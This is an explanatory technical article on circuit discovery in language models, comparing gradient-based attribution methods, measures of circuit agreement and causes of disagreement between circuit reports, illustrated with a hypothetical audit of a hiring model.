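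A few mistakes near the cut-off can still change the circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (written L4H11 in the paper) had the seventh-largest exact effect on the IOI task, at 0.765, but its gradient estimate of 0.174 ranked it 27th. An analyst who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would have left it out. The correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the problem. Zhang and Wang describe 4.11 as a duplicate token head, whereas Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous token head.

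### RelP and GIM

RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, whereas curvature corrections keep the gradient and add to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In practice, RelP runs an ordinary backward pass but holds certain quantities constant, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer. It takes the same amount of computation as plain attribution patching.

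RelP handles activation functions in a similar way. It writes the output as the input times a factor, and holds the factor constant. For the saturated component, the factor is 0.950 / 3 = 0.317. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives the exact effect, 0.950, because the corrupted activation is 0. If it were 1, the true effect would be 0.318, but the rule would give 0.633. The rule replaces the slope at the clean point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point, which often gives a better estimate but can also overshoot.

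On 100 IOI prompts and eight models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP tracked exact patching more closely than plain gradient estimates did. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. These results therefore support using RelP to rank MLP blocks on this task, but not quoting its scores as effect sizes. The analyst also has to choose rules that suit each model's architecture, and to report that choice.

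GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) addresses a different problem, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens that carry the same name. If the attention score of one falls, the softmax gives more weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. If both scores fall, attention moves to other words and the head loses the name. The paper argues that this effect makes gradients understate important components. GIM adjusts the softmax temperature (which controls how evenly attention is spread) in the backward pass, freezes the normalisation layers and normalises the gradients. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on circuit localisation but does not establish exactly why each change helps.

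Zhang and Wang got very different results when they compared GIM with exact patching of individual heads. GIM's top-5 error was higher than the plain estimate's in 12 of 13 cases, and on the IOI task with GPT-2 small it was 55% against 18%. On factual completions with Llama-3.1-8B, GIM recovered 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for the plain estimate.

Both findings can be right, because they concern different interventions. In a faithfulness test, a part can lose its backups along with everything else outside the circuit, so a method that credits parts with backups should do well. Exact patching of one head leaves the backups in place, so the measured effect is small, and a method that scores the head highly looks wrong. Zhang and Wang agree that the two aims are distinct, though they didn't test whether self-repair explains the gap. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't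 use GIM's success on whole circuits to justify its score for a single head.

### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

Another approach is to patch a few components and use their errors to correct the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called Guided-AP. Errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components with high, middling and low estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched component. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, it would add 0.03. Adding the mean, 0.124, would let one unusual component distort all the other estimates. The method uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

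With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead based the correction on the errors of the top-scoring neurons, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. An auditor should therefore be wary if a filer checked only the highest scores and assumed similar errors elsewhere. But patching the neurons with the largest estimates identified the ten most important ones almost perfectly without any correction.

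Guided-AP can also estimate each head's typical error from some prompts and correct for it on others. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% in two models. But on IOI it raised the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the heads had been measured mainly on prompts where their estimates were large. Where the correction helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computing time it required. For an audit of a few hundred applications, exact patching would be a better use of that time.

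### When to measure the exact effect

Some analyses don't need estimates. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 144,000 runs, or 24 minutes at a hundred runs per second. Estimates are worth using, despite their errors, when there are too many parts to patch, as with the edges of most models or the individual neurons of large ones. Even then, the analyst can use estimates to choose the circuit and then patch each part of it. For a circuit with one per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, that would take under an hour on the same prompts. A filing that claims a component contributes to a behaviour should therefore report the component's exact effect. The analyst should also patch the parts just below the cut-off, where head 4.11 would have been.

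A gradient estimate can be used without its own exact check when a mistake about any single part would not change the conclusion, and when exact measurements on the same model, task and kind of component show that errors are small. Neurons measured after their activation function are a promising case, with median errors of 4–6% in two Pythia models. Good results elsewhere are not enough, since Pythia-410M had a top-5 error of 22% on one task and 69% on another.

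Gradient estimates are riskiest when they are used to claim that a model lacks some mechanism. If a head in the hiring model reads the applicant's name through saturated attention, its gradient score may be close to zero, and the company's analyst would never patch it. Spot checks help little because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a random sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including any particular one. Such a sample shows the typical error but probably misses the largest.

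Kramár and colleagues offer a better check. After setting aside the top-scoring components, they patch random subsets of the rest, with many components in each subset. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect the estimate missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true of components that compensate for each other when patched. But it would let the company replace "no other component uses the name" with a numerical limit on the effect of any one of those components, for the prompts it tested.

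## How much do the resulting circuits differ?

A single bad estimate can drop an important head from a circuit, as happened with head 4.11. To judge how much whole circuits differ, an auditor needs a measure of agreement and the value that measure would have for two circuits picked at random.

### Measures of agreement

Rank correlation compares two complete lists of scores before anyone applies a cut-off. Kendall's τ gives every pair of edges the same weight. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and if an analyst keeps the top 200 edges, only 1.2% of the pairs include at least one of them. If a second list had those 200 edges at the bottom and the rest in the same order, the two 200-edge circuits would share no edges, but τ would still be 0.98.

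Top-k overlap is the share of one list's top k parts that are also in the other's top k. Unimportant parts don't affect it, but every omission lowers it equally. On the IOI task, Zhang and Wang found that plain gradient estimates recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects in GPT-2 small. The one missing head must be 4.11, which has the seventh-largest effect. Missing only the 20th-ranked head would also give a score of 95%.

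The Jaccard index divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number found in either. It can compare circuits of different sizes, but the more their sizes differ, the lower its maximum. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for circuits in a transformer that writes formulas to fit numerical data. When they judged circuits by accuracy, the circuit for producing a logarithm had 50 components if they ablated the rest with average values, and 84 if they used values from corrupted inputs. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.60.

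If two circuits each contain k edges drawn at random from |E|, they share k²/|E| edges on average, so the chance level is about

Jaccard index by chance = k / (2|E| − k)

For 200 of GPT-2 small's edges, this is 0.003. The table converts other values into shared edges.

| Jaccard index | Edges shared by two 200-edge circuits | Share of each circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (chance) | about 1 | 0.6% |
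| 0.04 | about 15 | 8% |
| 0.56 | about 144 | 72% |
| 0.8 | about 178 | 89% |

An index of 0.04 is therefore 13 times the chance level, but each circuit still lacks 92% of the other's edges. The chance level is much higher for circuits that take up more of the graph. It is 0.10 for two sets of 26 heads out of 144, and between 0.25 and 0.64 for the circuits that van Breda and Acar found, which cover 40–78% of their model.

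Cohen's kappa compares what two circuits do instead of what they contain. The analyst runs both on the same prompts, records whether each gets the right answer, and calculates

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 95%, Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0.72. Two circuits that fail on exactly the same prompts have a κ of 1 even if they share no edges. κ is hard to interpret when failures are rare. If each circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, and never on the same prompt, they agree on 99.8% of prompts but κ is about zero.

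### Resampling and rewording the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. They report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean. For exact effects it was about 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 typically varied by about 0.05 across prompts. For EAP's estimates it was often above 1, so the estimates add variation beyond the real differences between prompts.

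These figures describe single prompts, but analysts build circuits from averages over many prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error would be 1.6% of the average for a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and 3.2% for a coefficient of 1. Errors of this size matter only for edges near the cut-off. Suppose an analyst keeps 200 edges, of which 150 are clearly above the cut-off, and 100 others are practically tied for the last 50 places. Two samples of prompts would give circuits that share about 175 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.78. If only 50 edges are clearly above the cut-off and 1,000 are practically tied for the other 150 places, the index falls to 0.22.

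Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits vary with the sample of prompts. They drew 100 datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared every pair of circuits. They also compared circuits found on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

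The bootstrap average covers eight combinations of model and task, but the paraphrase average covers only five. One of the three it omits is GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the circuit was a single edge and the index was 1.00. That was the only combination to reach 0.8 under the bootstrap, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. The table shows the five combinations that all three tests cover. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

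| Model and task | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
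| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

On a like-for-like basis, the bootstrap average is 0.43, so the gap is wider than in the headline figures. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. On the IOI task, the two tests also produced very different circuit errors, which suggests that something else about the data or settings differed between them. On Greater-Than, the errors were similar, but paraphrasing still produced more stable circuits than the bootstrap did. This may be because a paraphrase can leave the years in a prompt unchanged, while the bootstrap changes how often each prompt counts.

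### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG and compared the resulting circuits with the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, one circuit's Jaccard index with the typical circuit was 0.086, and on IOI the lowest was 0.071.

These circuits were tiny, with 3 to 33 edges. The figure of 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one. The figure of 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three, and it could not have been above 0.36 because the circuits differ so much in size. On IOI, each of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour has several explanations.

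The circuits on Greater-Than did better, with errors mostly about 0.20, but these results also call for caution. Five of the seven versions used the same ablation, and all five had the same circuit error and the same KL divergence to two digits, even though their circuits ranged from 10 to 23 edges. One would expect this if such small circuits had little effect on the output and the ablated rest of the model largely determined it. By comparison, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or several hundred in GPT-2 small.

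The results show that edge selection can be sensitive to a single change in method. In one comparison on Greater-Than, the only change was to take the median of the scores across prompts instead of their sum. The circuit went from 16 edges to 10, and the reported overlaps imply that the two circuits share at most three edges.

Results for GPT-2 small are less discouraging. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. The edge from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output was in 92% of them. Méloux and colleagues count seven edges present in more than 80% of the circuits, although their list of frequencies shows only four. A small core of edges appears to recur across most settings, while the other edges vary.

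This concentration also raises the chance level. Two circuits of 200 edges drawn at random from those 464 would have a Jaccard index of 0.27, compared with 0.003 if they were drawn from the whole graph. An index above 0.003 shows only that two methods select edges from the same region of the model, which they might do for any task.

### A more stable score

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when the analyst draws new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much the faithfulness of a single fixed circuit varies between prompts, since it can be good on average and very poor on particular ones.

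To reduce resampling variance, they propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). It takes gradients along the same path as EAP-IG but weights them differently:

EAP-IG score = total change in activation · average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step · change in activation during the step)

When the activation of the saturated component from earlier was the square of the input, EAP-IG gave 1.51 instead of 0.950. Half of the gradients came from the first quarter of the activation's range, where the metric is steepest, so EAP-IG gave them half of the total weight. CEAP gives them a quarter and, with enough steps, produces 0.950.

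Wu and colleagues prove a more general result. If the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the size of their exact effects, while EAP-IG may not. In their counterexample, two branches have exact effects of 0.67 and 1. EAP-IG gives them 1.11 and 1, which reverses the order. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

The proof does not cover branches that interact, as they do in a transformer. When either of two heads is enough to produce the behavior, corrupting one has exactly zero effect. In a simple model of this case, however, CEAP and EAP-IG both assign each head half of the joint effect. That may help an auditor who is looking for backup heads, but it means CEAP's scores are not always closer than EAP-IG's to patching results.

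To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Four sets give only six pairs per comparison, so small differences are uncertain. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five in Hanna and colleagues' work. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to CEAP's better weighting, which is plausible, although their theorem is about the order of the scores, not sampling.

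The more stable circuits were not consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the subject–verb agreement templates, but results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges while the whole model moves from the corrupted input to the clean one. A faithfulness test holds everything outside the circuit at its corrupted values, so the activations inside follow a different path from the one used for scoring. A method can also be stable without being right, since one that always returned the same 200 edges would have a perfect Jaccard index.

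### Different wording, different circuits

Using more prompts or improving the scores will not remove rephrasing variance if the model handles different wordings in different ways. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from various templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

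The two studies compared different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the average of 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. Some of Wu and colleagues' templates for that task also differ in more than wording. The next verb has to agree with the first noun after "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the second noun after "The teachers the parent". Both count as subject–verb agreement, but a model could reasonably process them differently.

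The circuits for these two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, about 11 times the chance level for circuits of that size. When Wu and colleagues ran the second prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the wrong verb form became more probable than the right one. The probability of the right form minus that of the wrong form was −0.224, compared with 0.120 in the full model. Despite the low overlap, the second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, giving a difference of 0.257, compared with 0.353 in the full model.

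The IOI templates are closer to true rewordings, and Wu and colleagues report that they also produce different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which per-prompt IOI circuits clustered into recurring "prompt families". It suggests that some of the instability for whole tasks comes from systematic differences between templates.

Training a model to use fewer connections doesn't seem to make its circuits consistent across templates. Wu and colleagues compared circuits across templates in a sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights and a dense model of similar quality. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average Jaccard index was 0.31 for the sparse model and 0.37 for the dense one. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also raised the overlap between unrelated tasks by a similar amount.

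Wu and colleagues conclude that one comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible, but experiments on a few tasks and small models support only the weaker claim. Even so, a company that finds its hiring model's circuit using one résumé layout should not assume that the same circuit handles other layouts.

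### One circuit, uneven results

Sample-wise variance can look alarming. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in metric / full model's change in metric)|

where the change is from the corrupted input to the clean one, and 0 is a perfect score. For one subject–verb prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

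Most of this comes from dividing by a small number. If the metric changes by 0.5 in the full model and 0.3 in the circuit, the gap is 0.2 and unfaithfulness is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If it changes by 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit, the gap is still 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's metric hardly changed. The absolute gap tended to be smaller on those prompts.

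They also found that a circuit of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the total score on such prompts. When the model responds more strongly, most of the increase comes from the highest-scoring edges, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling, so the edges left out of the circuit matter relatively more on weak prompts. Wu and colleagues regard this variance as largely harmless. An auditor of the hiring model would do better to look at the absolute gap, because an error of 0.2 in an applicant's score can change the ranking whatever the ratio.

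### Averaging over paraphrases

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues treat differences between paraphrases as noise and use a spectral method to try to remove them. For each of 100 task examples, they average the gradients over five paraphrases. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each layer's averaged gradients, keeping those that account for 95% of the variation. A component ranks highly if the gradients in its layer point in a consistent direction and the component has a large share in the directions kept.

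On GPT-2 small, the ranking identified heads whose corruption damages the behaviour about as well as EAP and EAP-IG did. On IOI, its top ten heads were all in the published 26-head circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Ten random heads would include about two from that circuit.

The method ranks 168 units (144 heads and two weight matrices from each MLP block), so it cannot show which connections matter. The evidence for consistency is also indirect, because the main experiments measure how well the ranking predicts the effect of patching and do not compare rankings from separate sets of paraphrases. Averaging would make such rankings more alike even if the model used a different circuit for each wording. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this is common, and the average might then not describe how the model handles any single wording.

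### Four sources of disagreement

When two reports name different circuits, there are four places to look for the cause.

| Source | What differs between the reports | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Type of prompt, corruption, ablation or task metric | Run both methods with the same choices |
| Estimation error | How closely the scores match exact effects | Patch the disputed parts directly |
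| Sampling | Which prompts the analyst happened to draw | Repeat the analysis on fresh prompts, and on more of them |
| Selection | How the analyst combines scores, sets the cut-off and cleans up the circuit | Apply one rule to both sets of scores, then vary the cut-off |

Differences in the question are easy to overlook because the behaviour may have the same name in both reports. Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise at nine strengths. The circuits changed with the strength, and agreement was most erratic at about 0.2. A study that used a single strength would not have revealed this variation, however many prompts it included.

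The sources also compound one another. If gradient estimates double the coefficient of variation, as EAP did in the GPT-2 small measurements, the analyst needs four times as many prompts to estimate an edge's average score with the same relative precision. With a strict cut-off, small errors in these averages then cause edges to be missed.

Suppose the two analysts in the hiring audit each report a circuit of 200 edges for the effect of the applicant's name, and the circuits share only 15 edges. The analyst who swapped names used EAP, and the one who added noise used EAP-IG. The auditor could ask both to use the same name pairs and the same selection rule, and to measure the exact effects of the edges they disagree on. If the overlap rises to 170 edges after they adopt the same pairs, most of the disagreement arose because the analysts were asking different questions. Collecting more applications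 would not have resolved the disagreement, because each analyst would have become more certain of a different circuit.

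## Does disagreement mean that one circuit is wrong?

Two analysts can report different circuits without either having made a mistake. A numerical version of the toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how. Only two components matter, A and B, each equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If either component is enough to produce the behaviour, the task metric is

M = A + B − AB

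which equals 1 unless both components are 0. Corrupting A in the clean run leaves M at 1, because B is still 1, so A scores 0 under noising. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises M from 0 to 1, so A scores 1 under denoising. The same goes for B. If the behaviour needs both components, the metric is M = AB and the scores reverse.

Averaged gradients are the same when either component is enough to produce the behaviour and when both are needed. As A and B increase together from 0 to 1, with both equal to t, the gradient for A is 1 − t if either component is enough and t if both are needed. Both gradients average 0.5 over this path. The average is also 0.5 if each component adds half of the effect.

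| How A and B combine | Noising A | Denoising A | Averaged gradient for A | Patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: A + B − AB | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are needed: AB | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each adds half: (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct, because each column measures something different. The averaged gradient splits the joint effect equally, so an auditor who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether removing A would stop the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged.

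### AND gates and OR gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates and work out which edges each type of method should find. Noising finds every edge of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds every edge of OR and ADDER gates. Most published methods use noising, so they can miss edges of OR gates. Gradient estimates taken at the clean point miss both inputs of an OR gate because they give each a score of zero.

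When either of two edges can carry the signal alone, ACDC finds only one of them. It cuts the first edge it tests, because the other still carries the signal, and then has to keep the second. Testing the edges in the opposite order reverses the result, so two runs can produce circuits that share neither edge but both reproduce the behaviour perfectly. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a test on a one-layer transformer whose two heads formed an OR gate. None of the three methods tested, including ACDC, found both inputs to the gate.

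A better search would not necessarily fix this, because the smallest fully faithful circuit contains only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues propose running the same method in both directions, noising and denoising, and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also recommends combining the two directions and describes the extra computation as minimal.

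The sorting works only if the two cut-offs are comparable. If an edge has an effect of 0.5 in each direction, and the analyst sets the cut-off at 0.4 for noising and 0.6 for denoising, the procedure will wrongly assign it to an AND gate.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models contain something close to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in the IOI circuit, backup heads replaced most of their contribution. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, and cite earlier work in which compensation restored about 70% of the disabled component's contribution. At that rate, a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would score 0.3 under noising.

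Unlike the inputs of an OR gate, which are both active on the clean input, a backup head does little until the main head fails, so noising it changes almost nothing. Denoising it also has little effect, because the restored activation comes from a clean run in which the head was nearly inactive. Patching in both directions can therefore miss a pure backup head, and the analyst has to disable the main head first to detect it.

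*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks strike together, either would have been enough to break it, and the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, hers preempts his. Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller writes that ablation would reveal the main head but not its backup, which is right as long as the backup compensates only partly. Overdetermination is harder to detect because disabling either cause alone has no effect, so the analyst has no obvious component to disable first.

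Redundancy shouldn't be the default explanation for disagreement, however. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still has a measurable effect of its own.

### How many circuits can fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could list every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each circuit on its own, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

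Some of these explanations contradict one another. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. Another checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and accepts either. The researchers found places in the same network where each algorithm matched the internal states perfectly, even when they intervened on those states.

The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, which suggests that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. Candidate circuits can also match XOR easily because it has only four combinations of inputs. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out more candidates, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model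 to check.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.04. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. The researchers call the overlap close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

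They also argue that both circuits are active in normal operation, so neither is merely a backup. But their own removal test does not fit the idea that the circuits are two independent routes. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the second circuit were enough within the full model, the model should have stayed accurate. Perhaps both circuits depend heavily on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps the remaining edges outside both circuits interfere.

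Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common. With those 11 edges alone, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, so the circuits seem to have a small core. The researchers reduced this core to three edges, which still gave 86.7% accuracy. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing them from the other circuits reduced average accuracy to 52%. However, when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found good circuits for each that used none of the three edges.

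Head 10.7 is a surprising core for this task because it is one of the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely in the full model. A plausible explanation is that the head cannot focus on particular words when everything else is zero. It would then spread its attention evenly and suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up more likely. If so, the three edges solve the task with a shortcut the full model doesn't normally use. A circuit's success in isolation shows what its edges can do, which may differ from what they do in the full model.

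Fewer circuits meet stricter requirements. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports Jaccard indices as low as 0.06 between circuits found with Edge Pruning when the circuits only had to choose the right name. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34.

### Different edges, same function

Low overlap is weak evidence that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by running circuits on data they were not built from. The researchers used a copying task in which the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models,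 which produced 75 circuits.

Edges found in only one band's circuit also improved accuracy on the other bands, although the circuits looked specialised. Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model, which was always slightly lower than the average for circuits from the same band. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those that occurred in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others. The gain on the other bands was therefore 97% as large, and the lowest such figure for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges barely helped. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

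These results suggest that most of the apparent specialisation arose because ACDC had to choose between interchangeable edges. About nine in ten edges that appeared in only one condition also appeared in only one of the three samples. The researchers separately swapped the model's internal state at the end of the prompt between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched.

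A method that never detects different mechanisms would produce the same result, so the study included a positive control. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required recalling a memorised pair. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation test, which showed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLP blocks. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear.

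Even in the copying task, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. Pythia-1.4B's circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but its circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words had more edges. The gap still matters for an audit because a circuit found on common names might fail on uncommon ones for the same reason.

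These results also cannot be extended to every task, because they concern changes in word frequency within a fixed template. When Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure, the circuit for one prompt reversed the model's preference on another prompt. Other researchers have found ordinary inputs on which the published IOI circuit fails.

The study also includes a disagreement in which one method's circuits were plainly worse. On Pythia-1.4B, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size had a Jaccard index of 0.28. ACDC's circuits answered correctly 88% of the time and EAP-IG's 2% of the time. Even with five times as many edges, EAP-IG's circuits reached only 60%. The problem may be how edges were selected more than how they were scored, since the highest-scoring edges may not connect. Whatever the cause, an auditor could not have told from the Jaccard index alone which circuit worked.

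### Testing components or testing edges

Whether an auditor sees that two circuits differ depends on how the analyst runs them. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry clean activations, but in a source-level test, any component with at least one selected outgoing edge sends its clean output along all its outgoing edges. A source-level test therefore cannot distinguish two circuits that have the same sending components, even if they share no edges.

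Edge-level and source-level tests of the same edges can give very different scores. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions recovered about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in an edge-level test. A source-level test of those edges gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A source-level test can support the claim that a set of components is enough for a task, but it gives little evidence about which connections the task needs.

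*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives three possible reasons why the circuits differ: noise in the extraction, several small circuits that all meet the criteria, and several independent routes within the model. The experiments support the first two but do not settle the third. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, which is evidence against a complete backup route elsewhere in the model.

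### Two papers that could not both be right

Researchers also disagree about what a mechanism does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave competing explanations of the same behaviour. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. According to a third paper, in 2025, each was partly right, and their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

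An auditor in 2024 would have found two contradictory published accounts and could not have chosen between them from the papers alone. Averaging the accounts or counting their supporters would not have helped, because the answer depended on how each team had set up its experiments. Settling the question required new work on the networks themselves.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

The same approach can work for circuits. Four tests help to separate a difference in the question from redundancy and from error.

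| Test | Different questions | Redundancy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure disputed components exactly, under each report's own settings | Both reports' scores hold up | Individual effects under noising are small | A reported score fails under its own settings |
| Patch in both directions | Scores change with the direction | Noising gives little, denoising much; a backup head may show little in either | Little effect in either direction |
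| Patch disputed components together | Depends on how the components combine | Under noising, the joint effect is much larger than the sum | The wrongly included component adds nothing |
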